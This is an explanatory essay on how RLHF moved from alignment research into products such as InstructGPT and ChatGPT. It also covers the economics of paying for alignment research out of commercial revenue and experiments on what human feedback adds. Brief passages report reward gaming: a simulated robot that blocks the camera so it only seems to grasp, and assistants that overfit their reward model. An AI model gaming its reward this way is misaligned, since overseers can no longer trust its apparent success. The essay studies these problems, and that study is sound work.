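# The commercial success of RLHF products, investment pressure and the funding of alignment research

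## How human feedback training went from alignment research to products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare samples of the system's output, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system then learns to produce outputs that this model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed the modern version in 2017. They regarded it as alignment research, or work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including when people cannot easily check the result. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists RLHF as a key component of OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat.

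RLHF's move from alignment research to products raises two questions. The first is whether its commercial success drew investment into AI and led the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, to focus on more valuable products. The second is whether labs that fund a lot of alignment research, and now answer to investors, can keep that research free of investors' influence.

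### What a pretrained model does

A chat assistant starts as a pretrained language model. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this over an enormous amount of web text produces a model that has learned a good deal of grammar, facts and even programming.

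Such a model continues documents, and the continuation is often useless as an answer. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's alignment team, gave the example of asking GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might reply with similar requests about the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because a web page containing one such request could well list others. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give another example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, their paper on InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, as on an exam sheet.

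### The three steps of RLHF

InstructGPT is the standard example. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom it called labelers, and first had them write good answers to prompts. It then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. This method, supervised fine-tuning, is the main alternative to RLHF in the later argument over what RLHF contributed. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that imitation training treats an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym as the same sort of error. Supervised fine-tuning also needs people who can write a good answer, while RLHF needs only people who can recognize one.

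The second step fits the reward model. Labelers saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise choices. The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it outputs a single number r for a prompt and an answer. Its training rests on a formula that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, took from the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

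P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Chess ratings work in the same way: the gap between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that a labeler will pick A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the labeler's actual choice. If the labeler picks A, the loss is about 0.31. If the labeler picks B, it is about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores toward each other. Scores of 12 and 11 would give exactly the same prediction, because only the gap counts. (Seventy-three percent is also, by coincidence, about how often InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another, which gives some idea of how noisy this signal is.)

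In the third step no person takes part. The fine-tuned model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity it maximizes is not the raw score, however. It is

R = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and π₀(y|x) the probability that the starting model gave to it. The second term is a fine for drifting. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.23 points, and one that has become a thousand times as likely loses 0.69. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close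 to those on which the reward model learned, outside which its scores mean little.

An accident at OpenAI showed that this kind of training optimizes the reward as coded, even when the code is wrong. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that a coding error had reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. The model was therefore trained to produce what labelers liked least while staying fluent. Because the researchers had told labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model came to output explicit text whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem when it was over.

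Human feedback training takes far less compute than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues put the compute for training the largest InstructGPT model at 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

### Why alignment researchers built it

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that scores behavior with a number. A video game's score can serve as one, but nobody knows how to write one for scrambling an egg, and a system trained on a rough substitute may score well without doing the task. Christiano and colleagues linked this difficulty to worries that powerful systems would pursue objectives that conflict with human values. To address it, they learned the reward function from people's comparisons of one- to two-second video clips.

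The best-known result is a simulated robot that learned to do backflips from 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a clumsier flip. In another experiment described in the post, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only looked to the human judge as if it was grasping. Adding visual depth cues fixed that case, but Casper and colleagues class the general problem as a fundamental limit of RLHF, because the method trains for approval and people approve of things that are wrong on difficult tasks.

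Learning from human ratings was already an old idea, but the 2017 work made it cheaper. The system received human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with its environment, and the researchers estimated that training it to play an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labor at the US minimum wage.

Paul Christiano, the paper's lead author, later explained his motives in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought training on expensive human evaluations was impractical, so they took no interest in what would go wrong once it worked. Christiano expected it to go wrong because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could gain by misbehaving. He was interested in possible fixes. One was iterated amplification, in which people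 use AI assistants to help with questions too hard to judge unaided. His colleague Geoffrey Irving favored debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Both methods involve learning from an expensive evaluator, so both needed something like RLHF to work first.

The essay, written after ChatGPT's release, is both a memoir and a defense against critics who thought the work had done harm. But earlier papers support its account of the researchers' motives. The 2017 paper states the safety concern in its introduction, and Stiennon and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they worked on summaries of Reddit posts partly because of longer-term worries about misaligned AI.

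### The move to language, and into production

Christiano first planned to use simulated feedback at OpenAI, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to start with feedback from real people. The next step was a language version. In mid-2017, Christiano and Alec Radford built a prototype on an older kind of network, but it did not look good enough to scale up. Irving, who joined at about that time, was more convinced that language was the right domain and started a larger team in 2018.

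That team's first results, which Ziegler and colleagues published in 2019, were mixed. With 5,000 comparisons, they could make GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, continue stories in a happier or more descriptive style. With 60,000, they got summarizers that mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, apparently in part because copying is quick to check and copied sentences are usually true, but the researchers had wanted something else. Christiano took over after Irving left for DeepMind. In the follow-up, Stiennon and colleagues dealt with the problem by collecting comparisons in large batches, training the labelers closely and answering their questions in a shared chat room.

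According to Christiano, this second result seemed ready for production. Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products, and that group became a separate team led by Ryan Lowe. Others kept working on the oversight problem, studying tasks in which people need AI help with the parts. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to go back to theory, and Leike took over the team.

The production work became InstructGPT. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, dated January 27, 2022, announced that InstructGPT was now the default on the company's API, the service through which outside developers use its models. OpenAI said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. That date doesn't mark exactly when RLHF entered the product. InstructGPT models had been in beta for more than a year, but the early ones were trained only on written demonstrations,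 and the default models of January 2022 used a "similar but slightly different" method from the one in the paper. Some later API models are also hard to classify. Commenters on Christiano's essay disagree about whether RLHF includes text-davinci-002, which OpenAI fine-tuned on the model answers that human reviewers had rated highest. Under the narrow definition of RLHF, which requires training against a reward model, that is supervised fine-tuning.

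The product also influenced the research. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from people trying out OpenAI's models through its website, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were therefore "implicitly aligning to what customers think is valuable". They warned, for example, that a customer might want a model that keeps users on a platform for as long as possible, which the users may not want.

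ChatGPT followed in November 2022 as a free research preview. OpenAI (2022) said that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, adding conversations in which human trainers wrote both the user's part and the assistant's. It also said that the underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training early that year. The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice* contrasted ChatGPT with Galactica, a Meta bot released two weeks earlier and withdrawn after complaints about invented facts. The two shared the same basic technology, and OpenAI had hired hundreds of people to refine its own. The contrast suggests that human feedback mattered, but the products differed in other ways too, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect. How much of the money that followed ChatGPT was due to RLHF remains in dispute.

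Post-training, which is everything done to a model after pretraining, has changed a good deal since then. An AI model now often makes the comparisons. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), for example, uses a prompt that shows a model two candidate answers and instructs it to respond only with A or B. Labs also train on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or code that must pass tests. These tasks provide the "source of truth" that OpenAI said in 2022 its reinforcement learning lacked.

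### Alignment or capabilities?

Researchers usually contrast alignment research with capabilities research, work that mainly makes AI systems able to do more. RLHF does not fit neatly into either category. Ziegler and colleagues called their work important "both from a capability and safety perspective". OpenAI argued in 2022 that RLHF mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computing and data of pretraining. That describes the model fairly, but an ability is worth little to customers if they cannot use it reliably, so unlocking it can have much the same commercial effect as creating it.

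The InstructGPT researchers saw this as an advantage of the method. They reasoned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax, the loss in performance, time or money that comes from making a model aligned, and RLHF's tax was low. They even concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. But this mostly meant alignment with the user's instructions. In training, labelers put helpfulness to the user first, and when a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more of it than GPT-3 did. Christiano had been drawn to the method by the problem of how to supervise systems whose work people cannot judge. That problem was still open, and in his essay he rejects any loose equation of "RLHF progress" with "alignment progress". A project's label is therefore weak evidence of what it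 does, and anyone counting alignment papers, staff or budgets has to decide whether to include work like InstructGPT.

### Commercial pull and independence

Commercial pull is the tendency of money and staff to move toward work that improves products people pay for. How much of it RLHF caused depends on what investors and labs would have done if OpenAI had released ChatGPT with supervised fine-tuning only, or if somebody else had developed RLHF two years later. Questions about a lab's independence concern capital influence, which is any effect of investors, share value or the need to raise money on which research the lab does, publishes or acts on.

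The amount of investment RLHF attracted does not settle whether investors influenced alignment research. Even if RLHF made almost no difference to investment, OpenAI and its rivals would still have raised large sums on the strength of their models, and their alignment researchers would still work for companies with investors to satisfy. If it brought in many billions, some of that money might have paid for alignment work that no investor ever looked at, and the sum alone would not show that anyone had dropped a line of research or held back a finding to protect the share price. RLHF became part of a product even though researchers had chosen it on safety grounds, years before it earned anything.

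The more money a successful product brings in, the more a lab stands to lose from an unwelcome research result. If RLHF products greatly increased investment, they would also put more pressure on the lab's researchers. Whether researchers give in to that pressure depends on who sets their budgets, who can block a paper's publication, and how managers respond when a safety finding would delay a release.

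## What economic reasoning predicts when profits pay for alignment research

Selling products lets a lab spend more on research, but it also gives the lab reasons to favor some kinds of research over others. Economists developed much of the theory behind this decades ago, using examples such as heat-resistant metal and schoolteachers. For AI labs, the theory offers only predictions, some of which conflict.

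### Benefits that go to other people

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that a free market will very likely underinvest in research. Research produces information, which is cheap to copy. Society does best if everyone can use an existing result for free, but then nobody earns anything by producing one. Results are also hard to sell, because a buyer cannot tell what a result is worth before seeing it and has no need to pay afterwards. Patents solve only part of the problem. A patent on the discovery that a certain metal resists high heat might bring in money from people who use the metal, but hardly any from an inventor who hears of the discovery and tries related metals. Employees also take what they know to their next employer.

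Companies still pay for research when they can keep enough of the gains. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, Richard Nelson looked back on a 1959 paper that made a similar case about basic science. He thought most of it had held up, but conceded that firms do patent some basic results.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI safety, using RLHF and methods derived from it as examples. It concludes that spillovers and large upfront costs probably cause too little exploratory safety research. RLHF did spill over, since Anthropic and Meta built it into competing products.

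Another problem is that many of the people safety research protects are not customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many harms fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images. Stronger patents would not solve this problem, because a lab could own a method for protecting third parties and still have nobody to sell it to.

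Businesses do pay for some safety, though. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancellations, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agencies pay to make it safer. They generally spend more than would maximize their joint profits, since an agency with lower costs from accidents takes business from its rivals. The language model's provider may spend too little, because it recovers only part of the value of its safety work through access fees. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. The think tank CNAS (2026) likewise expects that demand for safety could rise or fall, depending on how AI companies choose to make money.

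This is also why the alignment tax matters commercially. A company that pays it gets only part of the benefit, because the rest goes to other people. If a safety method improves the product instead, the company will adopt it even without any concern for the public. RLHF was close to this second case because its tax was low and users clearly liked the results. But a low tax only means that a company gives up little by adopting a method, and customers will reward a product they like whether or not the method behind it solves the problem that worried its inventors.

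### Effort goes where the rewards are

Within a company, someone still has to decide what the researchers work on. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs that combine several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their leading example is paying teachers according to test scores. Critics expect teachers paid this way to drill the skills on the test and neglect to encourage curiosity and teach clear writing.

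In the formal version, a worker divides effort between an important task that nobody can measure and another that the employer can. The wage is

wage = β + α × (measured performance)

where β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus rate. The worker is willing to put in a certain amount of effort without any bonus, and cares only about the total, not about how it divides between the tasks. The job is worthless to the employer if the worker neglects the important task entirely. Now suppose α is above zero. Every hour moved to the measured task raises the worker's pay at no extra personal cost, so the worker moves all of them, and the employer ends up with nothing of value. If α is zero, the worker has no reason to favor either task and is willing to follow the employer's instructions. A flat salary is therefore the best contract, even when the employer has a good measure of one of the tasks.

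The result is this stark because an hour on one task is just as tiring as an hour on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider jobs in which effort on one task makes the other easier, which strengthens the argument for rewarding the measured task. Much of the disagreement about commercial alignment research is about which of these cases describes it.

A lab can measure an assistant's helpfulness through ratings, usage and sales, but it has no comparable measure of whether a training method would still work on a system whose output people cannot check. If managers reward what improves the product, the economic model predicts that researchers will drift toward methods like InstructGPT's, even if nobody decides to neglect the harder problem.

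Besides flat pay, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another. A lab could do this by giving long-term alignment research its own team with no product targets. But an executive would still set that team's budget, and investors may judge the executive by revenue. In their model, the employer also gives up the bonus because neglecting the important task would ruin the employer. Investors who would lose little if the lab neglected public safety don't have that reason to stop rewarding executives for revenue.

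### Racing against other labs

Competition can pressure even a lab whose owners care about safety to take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

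Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. The teams have no reason to change course when the gain equals the cost, at

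s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if µ is at least e × n. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, five teams choose 0.4 and two teams take full precautions.

Information increases the risk of disaster. With two teams and µ and e at 1, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if the teams learn their own capabilities, and it is also two thirds if they learn everyone's. More teams usually mean more danger, but extra teams reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that situation only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

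Firms in this model sell nothing before the finish, so it doesn't show what extra revenue would do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer, because its firms divide resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. When there are more firms, resources shift toward speed. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe once it arrives reverses at a critical market size. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors. In a crowded market, firms may keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, since they would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway.

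If this is right, the money that followed successful RLHF products could have made AI development safer or more dangerous. The products' success enlarged the labs' budgets and may also have drawn in competitors, and these two changes have opposite effects on safety.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares spending more on safety with slowing down. It models a "takeoff" from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When three labs race, the takeoff takes 18 months, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. Raising every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute lowers that chance to about 54%. A shared limit on research speed, chosen to serve the labs' joint interest, lengthens the takeoff to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. These figures depend heavily on the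 assumed scenario and are not forecasts, but they show how competition could undo much of the benefit of a lab's generous spending on alignment.

Gan's model also qualifies Arrow's point about copying. In the model, a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, so a lab gains when its rivals adopt its safety methods. Labs should therefore be fairly willing to publish research on preventing catastrophe, and less willing to publish whatever makes their assistant more pleasant to use. They would still do too little research on preventing catastrophe, because they count only their own losses.

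Economic models differ on how rivals respond to a careful lab. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, competitors slow down when one company credibly commits to caution. In Gan's, they slow only part of the way, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. In the two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the firm behind always races, while the leader advances a chosen distance beyond the current state of safety and then pauses. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find that competition can cause premature releases but can also make firms wait too long in the hope of learning from their rivals' experiments.

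There is some evidence that people behave as race models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The researchers attributed unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind, rather than to a taste for risk alone. The participants were playing a game, without the customers or boards of directors that AI companies have.

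### The budget effect and the selection effect

An invented example helps separate the effects of commercial success on a lab. Suppose the lab is considering two alignment projects that each cost 10. Project A, perhaps a better reward model, adds 14 to product value and 5 to public safety. Project B, perhaps a way of detecting deception in future systems, adds 4 to product value and 60 to public safety. The lab counts product value in full and gives public safety a weight w, which is 0 if the lab cares only about profit and 1 if it values a unit of public safety as much as a unit of its own product value.

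If the lab can afford only one project, it compares 14 + 5w with 4 + 60w and chooses B only if w exceeds 10/55, or about 0.18. If it can afford both, it can judge each project separately. A is worth funding for its product value alone, and B is worth funding once 4 + 60w reaches 10, at a w of 0.1. A lab with a w of 0.15 would thus fund only A while it was poor, and both projects once it was rich. This budget effect of commercial success favors public safety.

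The selection effect is a change in which projects the lab considers worth doing. Investors and employees who hold shares may press it to care less about anything that does not raise the share price. If success lowers this lab's w from 0.15 to 0.08, project B is worth only 8.8 to it, and it will not pay 10 for B however much money it has. A lab that started with a w of 0.25 would have chosen B while poor and produced 60 units of public safety, but once rich, with a w of 0.08, it would fund only A and produce 5.

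Success can change the choice even if w stays the same. Suppose the lab's customer base doubles, so A now adds 28 to product value and B adds 8, while the public benefits don't change.

| Situation | The lab funds B when w is |
|---|---|
| Original customers, room for one project | above 0.18 |
| Original customers, room for both | at least 0.10 |
| Twice the customers, room for one project | above 0.36 |
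| Twice the customers, room for both | at least 0.03 |

Growth makes B easier to fund if there is room for both projects and harder if there is not. Room can mean money, chips or the time of a few senior researchers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes a filing in which Anthropic says that research and paying customers both draw on "a single, fungible pool" of its computing power. According to the filing, demand for compute has historically exceeded what Anthropic could supply. A lab in that position may have plenty of money and still have to choose between A and B.

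Some research would reduce sales if it succeeded. A hypothetical project C, for example, costs 10 and is likely to show that a model already on the market is unsafe, which would lower product value by 30 and add 100 to public safety. The lab would fund it only if w, the weight it gives public safety relative to profit, were at least 0.4. If sales doubled and the potential loss doubled with them, this threshold would rise to 0.7. A larger research budget would not solve the problem, because the lab would still lose sales if the project succeeded.

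### The case for research at a commercial lab

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why people worried about powerful AI would start a company that builds it. As an argument for paying for alignment research out of commercial income, it needs four premises:

- Important safety research requires frontier models.
- A lab that builds such models is in a good position to put safety findings to use.
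- Frontier models are expensive, and selling products is how a lab can pay for them.
- The need to sell products does not divert the research from its purpose.

Anthropic argues that safety research needs frontier models because the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, methods such as debate work only on large models, and researchers must see how safety methods change with scale. It also thinks that only large models could provide convincing evidence of danger. This is plausible for much of the research, but not all of it. Anthropic's own essay mentions progress in interpretability (working out what happens inside a network) on vision models and small language models. It also proposes training dangerous traits into models too weak to do harm. The 2017 work on human feedback used simulated robots and Atari games. Researchers who do need access to a frontier model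 may not need to work for the company that sells it.

The claim about putting findings to use is well supported for methods that improve products. InstructGPT went from a research project to OpenAI's default model, and Anthropic argues that its later methods would have been impossible without RLHF. Anthropic adds that useful alignment work may encourage other developers to invest in safety. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, Anthropic believes that product work makes the harder research easier. But RLHF also spread to products at companies that did not invent it, so a discovery does not need to come from the company that sells the product. And a lab's ability to act quickly is of little use if the finding is one, like project C's, that the lab would rather not act on.

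The essay leaves the financial premise mostly implicit. It notes that training frontier models in 2023 still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. Anthropic meant that there was room for further growth, but governments paid for both projects, so the comparison equally suggests that public money could have paid for frontier models. The premise is stronger as a practical claim that customers and investors were offering money, while no government was offering to build a frontier lab devoted to safety. But paying for compute is different from paying for safety research. Gan calculates from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went to things other than serving paying customers. That share includes capabilities research, so it sets only a loose upper limit on what alignment research received.

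The premise about incentives is the weakest part. Andy Matuschak objected in his online notes that the essay never discusses the incentives of the founders, funders or staff, all of whom would gain from going faster. He wrote that if Anthropic believed it would resist those incentives, that claim needed extended justification. The essay does acknowledge that safety research at the frontier could speed up dangerous technology. It also reports that Anthropic had a first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it to the public. This delay is some evidence of a fairly high w, but Anthropic had much less to lose by waiting then. Special share classes and trusts are attempts to keep w high as the stakes grow.

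Anthropic also divides its work much like the invented example. "Alignment capabilities" covers new training methods such as RLHF, which are often commercially valuable. "Alignment science" tests whether those methods work and looks for their limits. Anthropic says that if the alignment problem proves nearly impossible, it will need alignment science to build a strong case for halting the development of advanced AI. A company would then have to pay for research that could end its own business, an extreme version of project C.

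### Alignment as product development

*The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay Jessica Dai wrote as a computer science PhD student at Berkeley, argues that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". Dai accepts that most people at OpenAI are not there solely to get rich. But she argues that an organization's objectives can differ from its members', and that a company selling a chatbot will always have revenue among its objectives.

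Dai gives two main reasons for thinking that human feedback methods are better suited to building products than to preventing catastrophe. The first is that it is easier to choose values for a generally useful product than values that would prevent catastrophic harm, and easier to average people's judgments than to deal with their disagreements. Being helpful, harmless and honest is a reasonable goal for a chatbot, and Anthropic's marketing made it a selling point. The second is that training on people's approval mainly changes how a model sounds. When Dai asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name started with M, both produced a shy, studious "Mei", although their makers had trained them to avoid offensive text. She finds it "a bit too coincidental" that the main alignment methods are so good for building products.

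The overlap between alignment and product quality is weaker evidence of commercial influence than it looks. RLHF, for example, began as safety research. A model that does what its user intends is also likely to sell well, whatever its developers' motives, so we should expect some overlap even at a lab with no investors.

Dai's argument works better as a claim about selection, which does not require bad faith. Suppose researchers try ten alignment methods for sincere reasons, and managers then give more staff and compute to the three that improve the product. After a few years the lab's alignment work will look like product development. This version fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model well. Dai sets aside interpretability, robustness and monitoring as separate branches of safety research, so her essay does not show that product work has crowded them out. She also grants that OpenAI and Anthropic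 might build good products and prevent long-term harm.

Anthropic and Dai could both be right, since more revenue may increase total safety research while reducing the share that serves the public. The practical disagreement is over whether research like project B grows with the business, and whether research like project C happens at all.

Records of compute and staff over time, with product-related alignment work separated from the rest, would be more useful for distinguishing the two accounts than a count of alignment papers, which should rise under both as the labs grow. If the budget effect dominates, the resources for alignment work with little product value should grow in absolute terms as revenue rises, even if their share falls. If selection dominates, those resources should stagnate or shrink while work on the assistant expands.

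A lab's priorities become especially clear when chips run short or a rival releases a better model. The selection account predicts that long-term research will then lose its compute first. If a lab protected that research through several such periods, it would be strong evidence against Dai's view.

The premises about access and use can also be tested. If outside researchers with good access to frontier models produced comparable work, and labs adopted their findings just as readily, there would be less need for commercial labs to do the research themselves. Labs' publications are also informative, but only if one can compare them with what the labs found.

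The most useful evidence, and the hardest to get, would come from cases in which alignment researchers found something that threatened a launch, a contract or a fundraising round. If the lab then delayed the product or published the result at real commercial cost, that would be evidence of a high w. A record with no such cases would be much weaker evidence, because a lab that never funded the research likely to produce them could have the same record.

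## Experiments and product trials on what human feedback adds

Like project A in the invented example, RLHF is alignment work that also improves the product. Its commercial value depends on how much more it improved products than supervised fine-tuning, the simpler method, could have. Experiments on this have measured raters' preferences, test scores and users' reactions, which are only proxies for sales.

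### InstructGPT and its baselines

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three sizes, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. Labelers compared its answers with those of GPT-3 and of versions that had gone through only part of the training. The test prompts came from customers who had none of their prompts in the training data. OpenAI hired the labelers through Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI after a screening test, and most of them lived in the United States or Southeast Asia.

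Labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. A carefully written prompt with examples improved GPT-3's answers, but labelers still preferred InstructGPT's 71% of the time. For a company that sells answers, the small model's result matters most, because a small model costs far less to run.

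This comparison does not isolate RLHF, however, because InstructGPT had learned from both written answers and rankings, and GPT-3 had learned from neither. A better test compares InstructGPT with a model of the same size that had received only supervised fine-tuning. InstructGPT won about 73% of the time. That is a clear advantage, but it took extra labor to produce the rankings, which covered some 33,000 prompts. The experiment does not show how much the supervised model would have improved if the contractors had spent that time writing more answers. On the other hand, the researchers used the reward model trained on those rankings to choose which version of the supervised model to keep, so the rankings had already helped that model a little.

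The percentages also do not show how much each method contributed. Labelers rated the supervised model above GPT-3 with a good prompt, but InstructGPT beat the two about equally often, so its win rates do not reflect that difference. Supervised fine-tuning also depends heavily on its examples. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, and labelers rated the resulting models below the one trained on the contractors' answers. They preferred InstructGPT to either the FLAN or the T0 model nearly 80% of the time.

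To check whether InstructGPT had learned only the tastes of the 40 people who produced its training data, the researchers hired other labelers. The new labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original 40. The result also held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

The supervised step took only 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute. RLHF took about 12 times as much, though that was still little next to pretraining.

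RLHF lowered the model's scores on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and on translation from French to English. The researchers recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. InstructGPT then passed GPT-3 on HellaSwag but stayed behind on the other three. Few customers would have noticed, because open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of their prompts, while classification and question answering, which academic tests favor, made up about 18%.

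Labelers' preferences already diverged from safety in places. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the supervised model was the least toxic and the one labelers liked least. The researchers suspected that its answers there were very short or broken, so the result is only weak evidence that people prefer toxic text. It shows that a model can score well on a safety measure by giving useless answers, and that ranking models by preference alone would hide the difference in toxicity.

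### Did larger models pay an alignment tax?

Anthropic ran a similar experiment soon afterwards. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described models of up to 52 billion parameters that learned from conversations with crowdworkers. Some workers asked the model for help and, at each turn, picked the better of two replies. Others tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one.

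The researchers then compared the models' average scores on seven standard tests before and after RLHF. Small models scored much worse afterward, a decline known as an alignment tax. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples, and did about as well as before when it did. TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, was the only test on which RLHF did not help the large models. RLHF also improved the programming of models already trained on code. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to deploy a model without this kind of training.

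However, the comparison was with untuned models, so it provides little evidence about whether good supervised fine-tuning would have brought the same benefits. An earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), is more relevant. It found that training models to rank answers worked much better than training them to imitate good ones, and that the advantage often grew with model size. But it compared training objectives, not finished assistants.

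Bai and colleagues also found that reward models trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Assistants trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke. Training on both kinds of data reduced the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, especially in large models.

The other problem was overfitting to the reward model. The researchers split their data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained an assistant against one and scored it with both. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, so some of the assistant's measured improvement was specific to that model.

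### The davinci models and Bing

Two models that OpenAI sold in 2022 provide a rough natural experiment. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning, partly on top-rated model outputs. It used RLHF to train text-davinci-003, which came out on November 28, 2022.

*How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* compares text-davinci-003 with the older text-davinci-002. Its publisher, Scale AI, supplied the human feedback for the newer model and so had an interest in a good result. Both models classified 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 got 87.2% right and text-davinci-002 got 91.6%, a difference of 11 reviews that could easily be chance. Without examples, the newer model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the older one's. The newer model was also much better at rhyme and meter. However, its outputs were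 about 65% longer, and when asked for one-sentence summaries, it averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for the older model.

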